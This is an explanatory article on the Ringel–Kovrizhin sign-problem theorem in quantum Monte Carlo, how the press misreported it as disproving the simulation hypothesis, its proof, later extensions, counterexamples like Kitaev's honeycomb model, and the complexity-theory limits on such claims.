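# The Ringel–Kovrizhin Sign-Problem Result and the Claim That It Refutes the Simulation Hypothesis

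## What did the 2017 headlines claim, and what was the paper about?

The Ringel–Kovrizhin result is a theorem about the limits of quantum Monte Carlo (QMC), a family of algorithms that physicists use to estimate the properties of quantum systems by random sampling. Zohar Ringel of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Dmitry Kovrizhin of the University of Oxford published it in Science Advances on 27 September 2017. They showed that for certain exotic phases of matter, these algorithms run into a fault called the sign problem, which no local change in the description of the system can remove. In early October 2017, news outlets reported the theorem as proof that we are not living in a computer simulation.

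The Australian magazine Cosmos first ran the headline *Physicists find we're not living in a computer simulation*, which the political site HotAir reused (2017). For the news agency UPI, Brooks Hays (2017) wrote *We're not living in a simulation, scientists confirm*. The abstract of *Quantized gravitational responses, the sign problem, and quantum complexity* (Ringel and Kovrizhin, 2017) begins with a belief physicists already held, that classical computers, meaning all machines that do not use quantum superposition as a computing resource, cannot efficiently simulate every quantum system. The rest concerns quantum Monte Carlo (QMC) and the systems on which it fails. The abstract does not mention simulated universes. In his blog post *Because you asked* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the whole abstract, invited readers to compare it with the news, and pointed out that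 the claim about the universe came from the popular articles, not the paper.

### From preprint to headline

Ringel and Kovrizhin had posted a preprint with almost the same abstract in April 2017. The link to simulated worlds came from the University of Oxford's press office, not from journalists. Phys.org carried the university's press release on the day of publication as *Gravitational twists help theoretical physicists shed light on quantum complexity* (2017). The release opened with the question of whether we are living in a computer simulation and mentioned the *Matrix* films in its second paragraph. It closed by returning to the idea that our reality is part of an alien experiment, and suggested that the work "may provide extra reassurance to some of us" on that point.

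The release also describes the finding in two ways, one much stronger than the other. The first is that the researchers found proof that simulating a certain quantum phenomenon in metals is "impossible as a matter of principle". The second, a few paragraphs later, is that no local QMC simulation can capture the phenomenon. The broader claim was the one that spread, although the narrower one is close to the paper.

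In Cosmos, Andrew Masterson reported the Ringel–Kovrizhin result as showing that constructing a simulation of reality is impossible "not just practically, but in principle". His opening lines, which the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted under the title *Matrix phobia?* (2017), say physicists have shown that life and reality cannot be the output of "a massive extraterrestrial computer", and call the finding "an unexpectedly definite one". An attentive reader could have noticed that the finding concerned one technique, because Masterson named quantum Monte Carlo further down, after the headline and first paragraph had already drawn the conclusion.

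Other outlets drew on the Cosmos article. Boing Boing (2017) credited Masterson on 3 October and reprinted a passage in which fears of living in the Matrix "can now be put to rest". Futurism's *Sorry, Elon. Physicists Say We Definitely Aren’t Living in a Computer Simulation* repeats Cosmos's misspelling of Kovrizhin as "Kovrizhi", which shows the borrowing. Its writer claimed that the study "definitively" confirmed that reality is not a simulation, but the sentence quoted in support leaves the question open. In it, Ringel and Kovrizhin say only that one "cannot exclude the possibility" of a physical obstruction to efficient classical simulation.

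On 4 October, Hays quoted two sentences from the press release and attributed them to the paper, including the one about a few hundred electrons needing more memory than the universe has atoms. Some writers hedged. Alfredo Carpineti (2017) titled an article for the site IFLScience *Quantum Mechanics Effect Appears To Prove We Are Not Living In A Simulation*. On the same day, The Next Web ran *Despite evidence to the contrary, we may still be living in a computer simulation* (2017), arguing that quantum computers might do what classical ones cannot.

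### How the authors reacted

A second Futurism article reported that the headlines had surprised Ringel and Kovrizhin, but it still described their study as "disproving" the idea of a simulated universe, even one on a quantum computer. The article drew on a New Scientist piece, which a physics blogger reposted as *Do we really live in a simulation?* (2017). In that piece, Ringel and Kovrizhin are pleased with the coverage but "a bit taken aback" by the conclusions, and Ringel says that whether we live in a simulation is not even a scientific question. The New Scientist writer also noted that the paper never mentions electrons, the particles that half the news stories were about.

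In an interview in Popular Science's *Good news! We're probably not living in a computer simulation*, Ringel reasons that if some phenomenon defeats every classical computer, "we can't be part of a huge classical computer". He adds that if the simulators had quantum computers, "that completely dissolves our claims". His phrase "our claims" suggests that he was willing, at least in conversation, to endorse some version of the inference. But the inference requires a phenomenon that no classical computer can simulate, which is a much stronger condition than the failure of one family of algorithms. Most likely, Ringel went along with a reporter's thought experiment without regarding his paper as a test of it. His only quotation in the press release is about physics, and describes an "intriguing link" between gravitational anomalies and computational complexity.

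### What it means to simulate a quantum system

When physicists simulate a quantum system, they calculate certain properties of a model to a chosen accuracy, which is much more modest than building a world. The model might be a grid of atoms that each act as a tiny magnet pointing up or down, together with a rule for the energy, the Hamiltonian *H*. They might calculate the average energy at a given temperature, or how strongly distant magnets line up.

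The difficulty is the number of possible arrangements. Ten such magnets have 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. A classical system is in one arrangement at a time, but a quantum system can be in a superposition of all of them. An exact description of a quantum system therefore generally needs a separate number for each arrangement, and each added magnet doubles how many numbers are needed.

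A method is *efficient* if the time and memory it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. If they grow as *N*³, where *N* is the number of particles, doubling the system multiplies them by eight, which a bigger computer can handle. If they grow as 2^*N*, a single extra particle doubles them, and going from 100 particles to 200 multiplies them by about 10³⁰. Boing Boing's writer confused the two kinds of growth, giving the rate as *n*² and explaining this as a doubling with each new particle, although under *n*² growth going from 100 particles to 101 adds only two per cent.

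Monte Carlo methods avoid writing out the full list by averaging over a sample of arrangements, each chosen with a probability proportional to its weight. For a classical magnet at temperature *T*, an arrangement with energy *E* has the weight exp(−β*E*), where β is the inverse temperature, 1/(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*). This weight is always positive. The statistical error shrinks as 1/√*M* for *M* independent samples, however long the full list is, so about a hundred samples are enough for a 10% error on a quantity whose spread is as large as its average. In *Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations*, Troyer and Wiese (2005) credit this property with making accurate simulations of millions of particles possible, provided that successive samples do not stay correlated for too long.

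### Turning a quantum system into a classical one

A quantum system does not come with such weights. Its *H* is a matrix, an arrangement of up and down magnets need not have a definite energy, and exp(−β*H*) is also an enormous matrix. QMC therefore translates the quantum problem into a classical one. The explanation below uses the world-line method, one of several ways to do this, as Pan and Meng (2022) describe it in *Sign Problem in Quantum Monte Carlo Simulation*.

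The physicist first cuts β into *L* thin slices of thickness Δτ = β/*L*, so that exp(−β*H*) becomes a product of *L* factors exp(−Δτ*H*). The next step is to insert, between consecutive factors, a sum over all the classical arrangements. Each factor then contributes an ordinary number that links one arrangement to the next. A single term of the whole sum is now a sequence of arrangements that ends where it began, and its weight *W* is the product of the numbers for all its steps. The weights of all such sequences add up to the partition function, *Z* = Σ*W*, which gives the averages that the physicist wanted.

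The frames stack up like an extra dimension, so a two-dimensional quantum system becomes a three-dimensional classical one whose third direction has length β. Physicists call this direction imaginary time because replacing *t* with −*i*β turns exp(−*itH*), the operator for ordinary evolution in time, into exp(−β*H*). The films are a bookkeeping device and don't show what someone watching the real system would see. The method produces averages for a system in thermal equilibrium. For motion in real time, the weights are complex numbers from the outset, as Pan and Meng remark, so this kind of QMC is poorly suited to computing a world moment by moment anyway.

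### The sign problem

The translation is useful only if the weights can serve as probabilities, since an algorithm cannot visit a film a negative number of times. *Quantum Monte Carlo in the Age of Many-Body Quantum Information* (2026) states that the key requirement is still that every weight be a non-negative real number. Quantum mechanics does not guarantee this, since the numbers linking one frame to the next can be negative or complex.

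The sign problem can arise with just one particle on three sites arranged in a triangle. In one of Pan and Meng's examples, each hop between sites contributes a negative factor. Going once around the triangle takes three hops, so the product is negative. On a square, the particle can only return to its starting site in an even number of hops, so the minus signs cancel. Electrons add another source of minus signs because they are fermions, and exchanging two fermions reverses the sign of the weight. The triangle example doesn't require fermions, so it is relevant to Ringel and Kovrizhin's theorem, which concerns systems of bosons, the other basic family of quantum particles.

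There is a standard way to carry on regardless, known as reweighting. The algorithm samples films according to the absolute value |*W*|, as if all the weights were positive, and keeps the sign *s* of each film, +1 or −1, as part of the quantity it measures. The true average of an observable *O* is then a ratio:

⟨*O*⟩ = ⟨*O s*⟩′ / ⟨*s*⟩′

The primes mark averages over the all-positive sample. The formula is exact. Its weakness is the denominator, the average sign. Troyer and Wiese show that ⟨*s*⟩′ equals *Z*/*Z*′, the partition function of the real system divided by that of the fictitious all-positive one. Partition functions are exponentials of free energies, and free energies grow in proportion to the number of particles, so the ratio is

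⟨*s*⟩′ = exp(−β*N*Δ*f*) = exp(−*aN*)

where Δ*f* is the difference in free energy per particle between the two systems and *a* is short for βΔ*f*. Plus and minus films cancel more and more completely as the system grows.

The statistical error does not shrink along with the average. Each sample of the sign is +1 or −1, so after *M* samples the uncertainty is about 1/√*M*, and the relative error is about exp(*aN*)/√*M*. To bring it down to a chosen value ε takes

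*M* ≈ exp(2*aN*)/ε²

samples. Suppose that *a* = 0.1, a value picked for illustration, and that a 10% error is good enough. The last column below assumes a machine that draws a billion independent samples a second.

| Particles | Average sign | Samples for a 10% error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 740 | under a microsecond |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 2.2 × 10⁶ | 2 milliseconds |
| 100 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 49 seconds |
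| 200 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 750 years |
| 300 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 360 billion years |

At 100 particles, a run of 100,000 samples should produce between four and five more plus signs than minus signs, while random scatter alone produces differences of around 300. Measuring the excess takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples for 100 particles and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for 200. With these numbers, a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about 35 more particles in the same time. Cooling the system also increases the number of samples needed, because *a* contains β. If Δ*f* stays the same, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the number of particles.

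The average sign usually decays exponentially, and recent reviews such as *Variational quantum computing for quantum simulation* (2025) give the same formula. But Pan and Meng describe models, including some of stacked and twisted graphene sheets, in which the average sign at low temperature falls only as a power of the system's size, so QMC remains practical despite the negative weights.

A sign problem also depends on how the system is described. Minus signs that appear when one lists each magnet as up or down may vanish when one lists pairs of neighbouring magnets instead. No system has a sign problem when it is described using the exact energy states of *H*, but finding those states takes exponential time in general. Troyer and Wiese proved that an efficient cure for all sign problems would also efficiently solve every problem in the class NP, roughly those whose answers are easy to check.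 Most computer scientists think that is impossible. The proof doesn't rule out cures for particular cases, and physicists have found many.

When QMC fails on a system, there may be a suitable description that nobody has found yet, or there may be none. In their 2017 paper, Ringel and Kovrizhin looked for a physical property that would show which is the case. For one class of systems, they found it in the thermal Hall conductance, the strength of the heat current that flows at right angles to a temperature difference.

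None of this vocabulary comes from the debate about simulated worlds. That debate distinguishes the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are living in a computer simulation, from the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. The argument concludes that at least one of three propositions is true. Only the third, as listed in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, is that we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

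## What did Ringel and Kovrizhin prove?

Ringel and Kovrizhin proved that a phase of bosons with a gapped bulk and a non-zero quantized thermal Hall conductance has no local sign-free QMC formulation. A phase is a family of Hamiltonians that can change into one another without the energy gap closing, so the theorem also covers models in the family that nobody has written down.

The April preprint, *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem* (Ringel and Kovrizhin, 2017), made a broader claim about all phases with "non-trivial gravitational responses" and supported it with a "sketch of proof". In the published paper, Ringel and Kovrizhin restricted the claim to the thermal Hall conductance and stated the condition that the bulk is gapped.

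### What the conditions mean

The standard example is the fractional quantum Hall effect (FQHE), a phase of strongly interacting particles in two dimensions, usually in a strong magnetic field at very low temperature. Creating an excitation in the bulk, or interior, takes a minimum amount of energy, called the gap. The edge has no gap, so excitations with arbitrarily low energy can travel along it. In the simplest cases they all travel in the same direction, which makes the edge chiral.

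At low temperature only the edges can carry heat. On a strip, the two edges carry it in opposite directions, and at equal temperatures the currents cancel. Warming one edge increases its current and leaves a net flow along the strip, at right angles to the temperature difference. Golan (2021), in *Geometric and computational aspects of chiral topological quantum matter*, gives the resulting thermal Hall conductance as

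*K* = *c*π*T*/6

in units where Boltzmann's constant and the reduced Planck constant equal 1. The number *c* is the chiral central charge. It is roughly the number of edge channels running one way minus the number running the other way, although some channels count as a half. It keeps the same value throughout a phase, so small changes to the material cannot shift it. This is the sense in which the response is quantized.

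Physicists call this response gravitational because a temperature gradient acts on a system much as a gravitational field would. Golan warns against taking the word literally, since the earth's gravity is usually negligible in these experiments. An anomaly occurs when a symmetry of a classical theory fails in the quantum version. In the gravitational case, the symmetry concerns the geometry of space-time.

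The word "local" is essential to the theorem, because without it a description in exact energy states would count as a cure for any sign problem. Ringel and Kovrizhin therefore allow only changes of description that a finite-depth local circuit can make. Each operation in such a circuit acts on a few neighbouring sites, and the number of layers of operations does not grow with the size of the system. The weights must also be local, and the model must repeat across the lattice with some finite period.

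Whether a system's sign problem can be removed depends on which transformations are allowed. Ellison, Kato and colleagues (2020), in *Symmetry-protected sign problem and magic in quantum phases of matter*, allowed only circuits in which every operation respects a chosen symmetry. Under that restriction, even the cluster state, a simple one-dimensional chain, has a sign problem that cannot be removed, although an unrestricted circuit can completely disentangle the state.

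Ringel and Kovrizhin chose bosons so that nobody could put the obstruction down to the familiar minus signs of fermions.

### Why a twist causes trouble

The two-dimensional system can be pictured as a cylinder of circumference *L*, with an edge at each end. In QMC, the last slice of imaginary time joins back onto the first. The last slice can be shifted around the cylinder by some fraction of *L* before it is joined. This is like sliding one end of a strip of chequered cloth sideways by an even number of squares before sewing the ends together. The pattern still matches at the seam, and every square has the same kind of neighbours as before.

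Local weights depend only on nearby sites, so the twist does not change their form. If they were all non-negative before the twist, they stay non-negative after it, and their sum cannot have a complex phase.

The edge of an FQHE system does pick one up. For the bosonic state that Ringel and Kovrizhin use as their example, increasing the twist by a fraction α of a full turn multiplies the partition function of a single edge by

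exp(±iπα/12)

with opposite signs for the two edges. This is the gravitational anomaly. A full turn, α = 1, brings the lattice back to exactly where it started, yet the phase has moved by 15 degrees. A single edge therefore cannot have a sign-free description.

The electrical Hall effect does not lead to the same conclusion, although it also produces quantized phases when a physicist threads magnetic flux through the cylinder. The flux itself puts complex phases into the weights, so a phase in the answer does not show that the original model had a sign problem. Ringel and Kovrizhin point to bosonic systems that have a non-zero electrical Hall conductance but no thermal Hall conductance, and that QMC can simulate after a local change of description.

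The cylinder has two edges, and their phases cancel in the full partition function. The gap in the bulk makes it possible to consider one edge at a time. One way is to twist the lattice fully near the right edge, reduce the twist gradually to zero between about ten and twenty correlation lengths into the bulk, and leave the rest untwisted. (A correlation length is the distance over which parts of the bulk influence one another.) The region where the twist decreases could in principle contribute a phase that cancels the edge's. Ringel and Kovrizhin argue that it should not, because the phase comes from an effect proportional to 1/*L* that a gapped bulk should not show. For interacting particles this argument is physical rather than rigorous, and their main proof uses a different one.

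### The proof by contradiction

1. Suppose that a local sign-free description exists. Then the transfer operator *T*, the matrix that links one slice of imaginary time to the next, has only real, non-negative entries. The matrix that shifts the whole lattice one unit around the cylinder also has only such entries, because a shift merely turns one arrangement into another.

2. *T* commutes with the shift, so the two matrices share a set of eigenstates. Each eigenstate has an energy and a momentum *k* around the cylinder. Because both matrices are real, the complex conjugate of an eigenstate is also an eigenstate, with the same energy and the opposite momentum, −*k*.

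3. The ground state of an FQHE system on a cylinder is unique. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about non-negative matrices, it can be written with no negative or complex entries. It therefore has zero momentum, and conjugation leaves it unchanged.

4. Take the lowest excitation on the left edge, with momentum *q* = 2π/*L*. The right half of the cylinder looks just as it does in the ground state, up to exponentially small corrections. Conjugating the excitation does not alter this, because the ground state is real. The conjugate excitation therefore also lives on the left edge.

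5. The left edge now has an excitation with momentum −*q* as well as one with momentum +*q*, so it must carry movers in both directions. A chiral edge carries them in only one. The assumption in step 1 is false.

None of these steps depends on the magnetic field or on how the particles interact. The proof takes the unique ground state and the one-way edge as known facts about the phase and doesn't derive them from a particular Hamiltonian. Ringel and Kovrizhin conclude that it covers every FQHE state without counter-propagating edge modes. When an edge has unequal numbers of modes moving in each direction, the thermal Hall conductance can still be non-zero, but step 5 no longer leads immediately to a contradiction, so the claim for those states rests on the less rigorous twist argument.

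Most of the proof uses only the fact that *T* is real. Step 3 uses its non-negativity. Complex conjugation acts here much like reversing time, which would send the edge excitations backwards, so the argument becomes harder when a Hamiltonian treats both directions of time alike.

### The kagome magnet and the vertex models

The kagome antiferromagnet is one example. Its atoms sit on a lattice of corner-sharing triangles. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point in opposite directions, but three spins on a triangle cannot all do so. Numerical work suggests that the magnet enters a chiral phase of the same type as the bosonic FQHE state if it also has some interactions between more distant atoms. The Hamiltonian has no preferred handedness, but the system has two ground states, one of each handedness, and settles into one of them.

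Step 5 then fails as it stands, because the backward-moving excitation on the same edge belongs to the other ground state. Ringel and Kovrizhin avoid this problem by arguing that, in a sign-free model, complex conjugation cannot turn one of the two ground states into the other. They prove this when *T* is symmetric or when its two largest eigenvalues are equal in size. For other cases they offer a conjecture, and they acknowledge that the result needs "some additional microscopic assumptions".

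The argument also does not apply to every kagome magnet. In *Intrinsic sign problems in topological quantum field theories*, Smith, Golan and Ringel (2020) note that physicists currently believe that the ordinary kagome antiferromagnet, which lacks the extra interactions, is in a non-chiral phase that admits a sign-free description.

The evidence from vertex models is weaker still. These are two-dimensional models whose configurations can be drawn as closed loops. One of them has the same partition function as the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, at its critical point. The Ising model has no sign problem, but nobody knows a local sign-free version of the loop model. The loop model also has a gravitational response that the Ising model lacks, since curvature in its lattice binds an electric charge. The two features occur together, but Ringel and Kovrizhin do not prove that the response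 makes the sign problem impossible to remove.

### Before and after 2017

*How Quantum Are Non-Negative Wavefunctions?* (Hastings, 2015) gave the first proof of an incurable sign problem. Hastings showed that no Hamiltonian for the double semion phase can be sign-free if it consists of commuting projectors, which are terms that each act as a yes-or-no test and give the same result in any order. Realistic Hamiltonians rarely have this form. Hastings also explained why the proof does not easily extend to the ground state alone. Ringel and Kovrizhin's 2017 theorem is not restricted to commuting projectors, but it covers a different set of phases. It does not apply to the double semion phase, which has no thermal Hall conductance.

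Smith and colleagues then removed the restriction for many non-chiral phases, including the double semion. Their criterion uses anyons, particle-like excitations in two dimensions that are neither bosons nor fermions. Rotating an anyon by a full turn multiplies the quantum state by a phase factor called its topological spin. In a sign-free phase, these spins must divide into complete sets of roots of unity, such as {1}, {1, −1} or {1, *i*, −1, −*i*}. The toric code, which is sign-free, has spins 1, 1, 1 and −1, which divide into {1}, {1} and {1, −1}. The double semion has spins 1, 1, *i* and −*i*. It does not meet the criterion because any complete set containing *i* and −*i* also contains −1. The proof covers abelian non-chiral phases, those with the simplest kind of anyon. The extension to other phases relies on a conjectured formula that has held in many examples.

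In the same year, Golan, Smith and Ringel (2020), in *Intrinsic sign problem in fermionic and bosonic chiral topological matter*, returned to chiral phases. They considered shifting only the right half of a cylinder by one site. In a sign-free model this merely rearranges configurations, so the partition function with the shift, *Z̃*, must be positive. In a chiral phase with *N* sites around the cylinder, it contains the factor

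exp[(2π*i*/*N*)(*h* − *c*/24)]

where *h* is the topological spin of one of the anyons, written as a fraction of a turn. Raising *Z̃* to the *N*th power turns this factor into exp[2π*i*(*h* − *c*/24)]. After dealing with a further factor that depends on microscopic details, Golan and colleagues conclude that a sign-free phase must have an anyon whose *h* equals *c*/24, up to a whole number. If no anyon does, the sign problem is intrinsic to the phase.

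The examples below come from their paper, with *c*/24 worked out from the values of *c* given there.

| Phase | *c*/24 | Anyon spins *h* | Intrinsic sign problem established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosonic FQHE at filling 1/2 | 1/24 | 0, 1/4 | Yes |
| Fermionic FQHE at filling 1/3 | 1/24 | 1/24, 3/8, 25/24 | No |
| One copy of the bosonic E₈ phase | 1/3 | 0 | Yes |
| Three copies of the E₈ phase | 1 | 0 | No |
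| Double semion | 0 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | No |

A "no" in the table means that the test is inconclusive. The test uses *c* only modulo 24, so it cannot distinguish a phase with *c* = 24, such as three copies of E₈, from one with *c* = 0. The 2017 argument does cover the three E₈ copies, because they have the two things it needs, a gapped bulk and edge modes that all run one way.

For chiral bosons, the 2020 criterion is narrower than the 2017 claim. But it also covers fermions and the determinant QMC methods used for them, which Ringel and Kovrizhin had set aside, as well as phases that become chiral spontaneously, as the modified kagome magnet does. Golan and colleagues found intrinsic sign problems in 98.5% of the first thousand bosonic Laughlin phases, the simplest family of FQHE states, and in 96.7% of the fermionic ones. The best-known Laughlin phase, the fermionic state at filling 1/3,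 is among the exceptions. The formula behind the criterion has passed many analytical and numerical checks, but Golan and colleagues knew of no rigorous proof of it for lattice models. They still wrote that the 2017 results "strongly suggest" a sign problem whenever *c* is not zero.

### A challenge to the definition

By 2025 intrinsic sign problems appeared to be the rule. Seo, You and colleagues (2025), in *Most topological orders forbid sign-problem-free quantum Monte Carlo*, derived a test from rotating half of a cylinder by 1/*n* of a turn. For each whole number *n* they compute the sum

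τ<sub>*n*</sub> = Σ *d*<sub>*a*</sub>² θ<sub>*a*</sub><sup>*n*</sup>

over all anyons *a*, where θ<sub>*a*</sub> is the topological spin and *d*<sub>*a*</sub> is a positive number called the quantum dimension. A sign-free phase must give a positive result every time. For the double semion every *d*<sub>*a*</sub> is 1, and τ₂ = 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so it fails. Of the 405 bosonic topological orders that they examined, 398 failed. Three of the other seven have known sign-free models, and four remain undecided. For chiral phases they relied on earlier work, including the 2017 theorem.

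Later that year, *Twisted quantum doubles are sign problem-free* (Shackleton, 2025) showed that QMC can simulate the double semion phase without a sign problem after all. Hastings, Smith and colleagues, and Seo and colleagues had tested whether a phase has a stoquastic Hamiltonian, one whose off-diagonal entries are all zero or negative in some local description. Such a Hamiltonian guarantees that every step in a QMC configuration has a non-negative weight. But QMC only requires the product of the weights to be non-negative when the configuration returns to its starting arrangement.

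Shackleton's simplest example is a magnet in which flipping one spin contributes a minus sign whenever it changes the number of domain walls (the boundaries between up and down regions) from odd to even or from even to odd. Any sequence of flips that restores the original arrangement must do this an even number of times, so the minus signs cancel. The same cancellation occurs in the double semion model. Shackleton simulated the model on a 16 × 16 lattice and found that the overall phase stayed at 1 at every step. The construction produces eight counterexamples among the 398 phases that Seo and colleagues had listed. It depends on keeping certain magnetic-like fluxes in the model frozen, and Shackleton leaves open whether that restriction is fundamental.

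None of these counterexamples is chiral, so they do not contradict Ringel and Kovrizhin. But they do show a limit of the 2017 definition of "sign-free", which requires every local weight to be non-negative. Signs that cancel only when a configuration returns to its starting arrangement may not cancel on a twisted lattice, where the configuration returns to a shifted arrangement. The proof therefore does not rule out a chiral phase whose signs cancel in Shackleton's way, although nobody has yet found one.

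## Does the theorem rule out simulation by every kind of computer?

No, the theorem excludes only local quantum Monte Carlo. The headlines' claim requires a similar limit on every classical algorithm, which computer scientists widely believe exists but have not proved. It also requires such a limit on quantum computers, and there is none for the lattice systems that the theorem covers.

### From one algorithm to all classical algorithms

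Ringel and Kovrizhin deliberately chose to look for an obstruction to efficient QMC because it is a more concrete goal than obstructing classical simulation in general, which they call "a rather ill-defined task". They also leave out two non-local kinds of QMC. Determinant QMC, the usual method for fermions, sums over all arrangements of the fermions in one step, so each weight depends on the whole system. Cluster algorithms group configurations so that positive and negative weights cancel before they can make the average unreliable.

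Aaronson's first objection is that the paper addresses a question about computational complexity without using the tools of complexity theory. The standard tool is the reduction, which shows that anyone with a fast algorithm for problem A could use it to solve problem B, which experts believe is hard. A reduction covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet, because it makes no assumption about how the algorithm for A works. Troyer and Wiese's proof about the sign problem is a reduction. The 2017 paper contains none, so its conclusion applies only to the method it analyses.

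Aaronson also points out that an efficient algorithm might use a non-local change of description. Rewriting a system in its exact energy states generally takes too much computation, but other non-local changes take little. A Fourier transform, for example, combines data from all *N* sites in only about *N* log *N* steps.

Aaronson replied to the remark about an ill-defined task that the task is well defined and "just ridiculously hard". He is right once someone has specified the input, the quantity to compute and the accuracy. This takes some care for a phase of matter, because the low-temperature thermal Hall conductance of the bosonic FQHE state at filling 1/2 is π*T*/6 for every Hamiltonian in the phase, so a program could print the correct value without simulating anything. A hardness claim would have to concern a quantity that varies between Hamiltonians, or a process whose outcome nobody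 knows in advance.

The introduction to the 2017 paper mentions a stronger reason to expect hardness. Some bosonic systems could serve as the hardware of a universal quantum computer, so a fast classical simulation of one would let a classical computer simulate every quantum computation fast. Golan and colleagues studied a series of chiral phases, labelled by a whole number *k*, in which moving anyons around one another carries out a computation. For every *k* except 1, 2 and 4, these movements are enough for universal quantum computing. Golan and colleagues' criterion establishes an intrinsic sign problem in 91.6% of the first thousand phases in the series.

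The overlap is suggestive but incomplete. The 2017 paper's main example, the bosonic state at filling 1/2, is the case *k* = 1. Exchanging its anyons only multiplies the quantum state by a phase factor, which is far from enough for universal quantum computation. Golan and colleagues found intrinsic sign problems in many other phases that are not universal either. An intrinsic sign problem is therefore poor evidence that a phase is hard for all classical algorithms to simulate. Aaronson made a similar point in a comment below his post, saying that general arguments for the hardness of simulating quantum mechanics already existed and that the paper doesn't really add to them.

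Even for QMC, the theorem sets no minimum on how severe the sign problem must be. Golan and colleagues note that carefully chosen models might have a decay rate small enough for practical work. With *a* = 0.001 instead of the 0.1 used in the earlier table, a thousand particles would need only about 740 samples for a 10% error. The number of samples would still grow exponentially, but it would not become a problem until the system was much larger.

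### Kitaev's honeycomb magnet

Kitaev's honeycomb model, which is solvable, shows how much difference the word "local" makes. Each atom has three neighbours, and its spin interacts with each of them through a different component, *x*, *y* or *z*. Spins on different sites do not produce the exchange signs of fermions, so the model counts as bosonic under the theorem. A weak magnetic field opens a gap in the bulk and leaves a one-way channel along the edge. The channel carries Majorana fermions, each of which amounts to half an ordinary fermion, and the chiral central charge is *c* = 1/2.

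This phase meets all the conditions of the 2017 proof. It also fails the 2020 test, since its anyons have topological spins 0, 1/2 and 1/16, none of which equals *c*/24 = 1/48. No local description of the lattice spins can therefore be sign-free.

Yet Nasu, Yoshitake and Motome (2017), in *Thermal Transport in the Kitaev Model*, computed the thermal Hall conductivity of this phase by QMC, with no sign problem. They first replaced the magnetic field with the three-spin interaction that a weak field produces, because the model then remains exactly solvable. They then rewrote the spins in terms of two sets of Majorana fermions. Spin operators on different sites commute and fermion operators anticommute, so the translation has to attach to each fermion a string of spin operators that runs along the lattice. This is what makes the change of variables non-local. The Hamiltonian becomes

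*H* = ½ Σ *c*<sub>*j*</sub> *A*<sub>*jk*</sub>(η) *c*<sub>*k*</sub>

where the *c*<sub>*j*</sub> are the fermions of one set. The fermions of the other set pair up into numbers η, each equal to +1 or −1, with one η for every bond in one of the three directions. Every η keeps its value as the system evolves. Once the η's are fixed, the remaining fermions move independently of one another, and the calculation goes as follows.

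1. Choose a value for each η.
2. Find the energies ε of the fermions by diagonalizing the matrix *A*. For *N* spins this takes roughly *N*³ steps.
3. Multiply together one factor of 2cosh(βε/2) for each energy. The product is the weight of this choice of η's, and it is always positive.
4. Propose a change to the η's, accept or reject it according to the ratio of the weights, and repeat.

Nasu and colleagues ran this for systems of up to 288 spins in the field, with 10,000 steps to let the system settle and 40,000 more to sample it. As the temperature falls, the thermal Hall conductivity divided by *T* rises, peaks at a temperature of about a tenth of the interaction strength *J*, and then levels off at π/12. The formula *K* = *c*π*T*/6 gives the same value for *c* = 1/2. A classical computer thus calculated the response that, according to the theorem, obstructs local sign-free QMC.

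The two results are compatible because the Kitaev calculation is not local in the theorem's sense. The fermions are not local combinations of spins, and each weight depends on all the η's. Kovrizhin would have been familiar with the approach, because he co-wrote one of the earlier papers that Nasu and colleagues cite for it.

The 2020 extension to determinant QMC does cover fermionic descriptions of Kitaev's phase, but Golan and colleagues make an exception for models in which the background that the fermions move through stays constant in imaginary time. They regard such models as exactly solvable and give the calculation by Nasu and colleagues as an example. Most additional interactions would make the η's fluctuate, so the exception would no longer apply. As long as the model stayed in the same phase, no locally sign-free determinant QMC could simulate it.

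Kitaev's model is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a phase with an intrinsic sign problem can never be simulated efficiently on a classical computer. But the model is one specially chosen Hamiltonian, and others in the same phase may be much harder to simulate.

For those, physicists can turn to other classical methods. Okubo, Nasu and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal Hall transport in Kitaev spin liquids*, added further interactions to the model and used tensor networks, which represent a quantum state as many small linked arrays of numbers. This method does not sample weights, so it has no sign problem. They found that the thermal Hall conductivity divided by *T* rises well above the quantized value on cooling and shows a pronounced hump. Ringel and Kovrizhin remark that tensor networks are also hard to use for FQHE states in very large systems. Two methods failing on the same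 phases may hint at a common cause, but that doesn't prove that all methods fail.

### From belief to proof

Making a general statement about classical and quantum computers requires complexity classes. Each class below is a set of yes-or-no problems, and "polynomial" growth counts as efficient.

| Class | What is enough to solve its problems |
|---|---|
| P | A classical computer and polynomial time |
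| BPP | The same, with random coin flips and an error probability of at most 1/3 |
| BQP | A quantum computer and polynomial time, with the same limit on errors |
| PSPACE | A classical computer and polynomial memory, with no limit on time |

Every problem in P is also in BPP, since an algorithm can ignore its coins. A quantum computer can produce coin flips by measuring a superposition, so BPP lies within BQP. BQP lies within PSPACE, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) mentions in passing. Altogether,

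P ⊆ BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ PSPACE.

The belief that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate all quantum systems corresponds, for yes-or-no problems, to BPP ≠ BQP. Both classes lie between P and PSPACE, so they would be equal if P and PSPACE were. A proof that BPP ≠ BQP would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE, a question that has been open for decades. Aaronson's second objection is that even if the paper had addressed complexity directly, it could at most have reported a belief.

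The belief has good support. Researchers have proved that quantum algorithms can beat classical ones in query complexity, which counts only how often an algorithm must look at its input. They have proved similar gaps in the number of bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem together. Aaronson also cites sampling problems, where the task is to produce random outputs with the exact probabilities a quantum device would give. If a classical computer could do this efficiently, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite tower of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to a finite height. Most experts consider that very unlikely.

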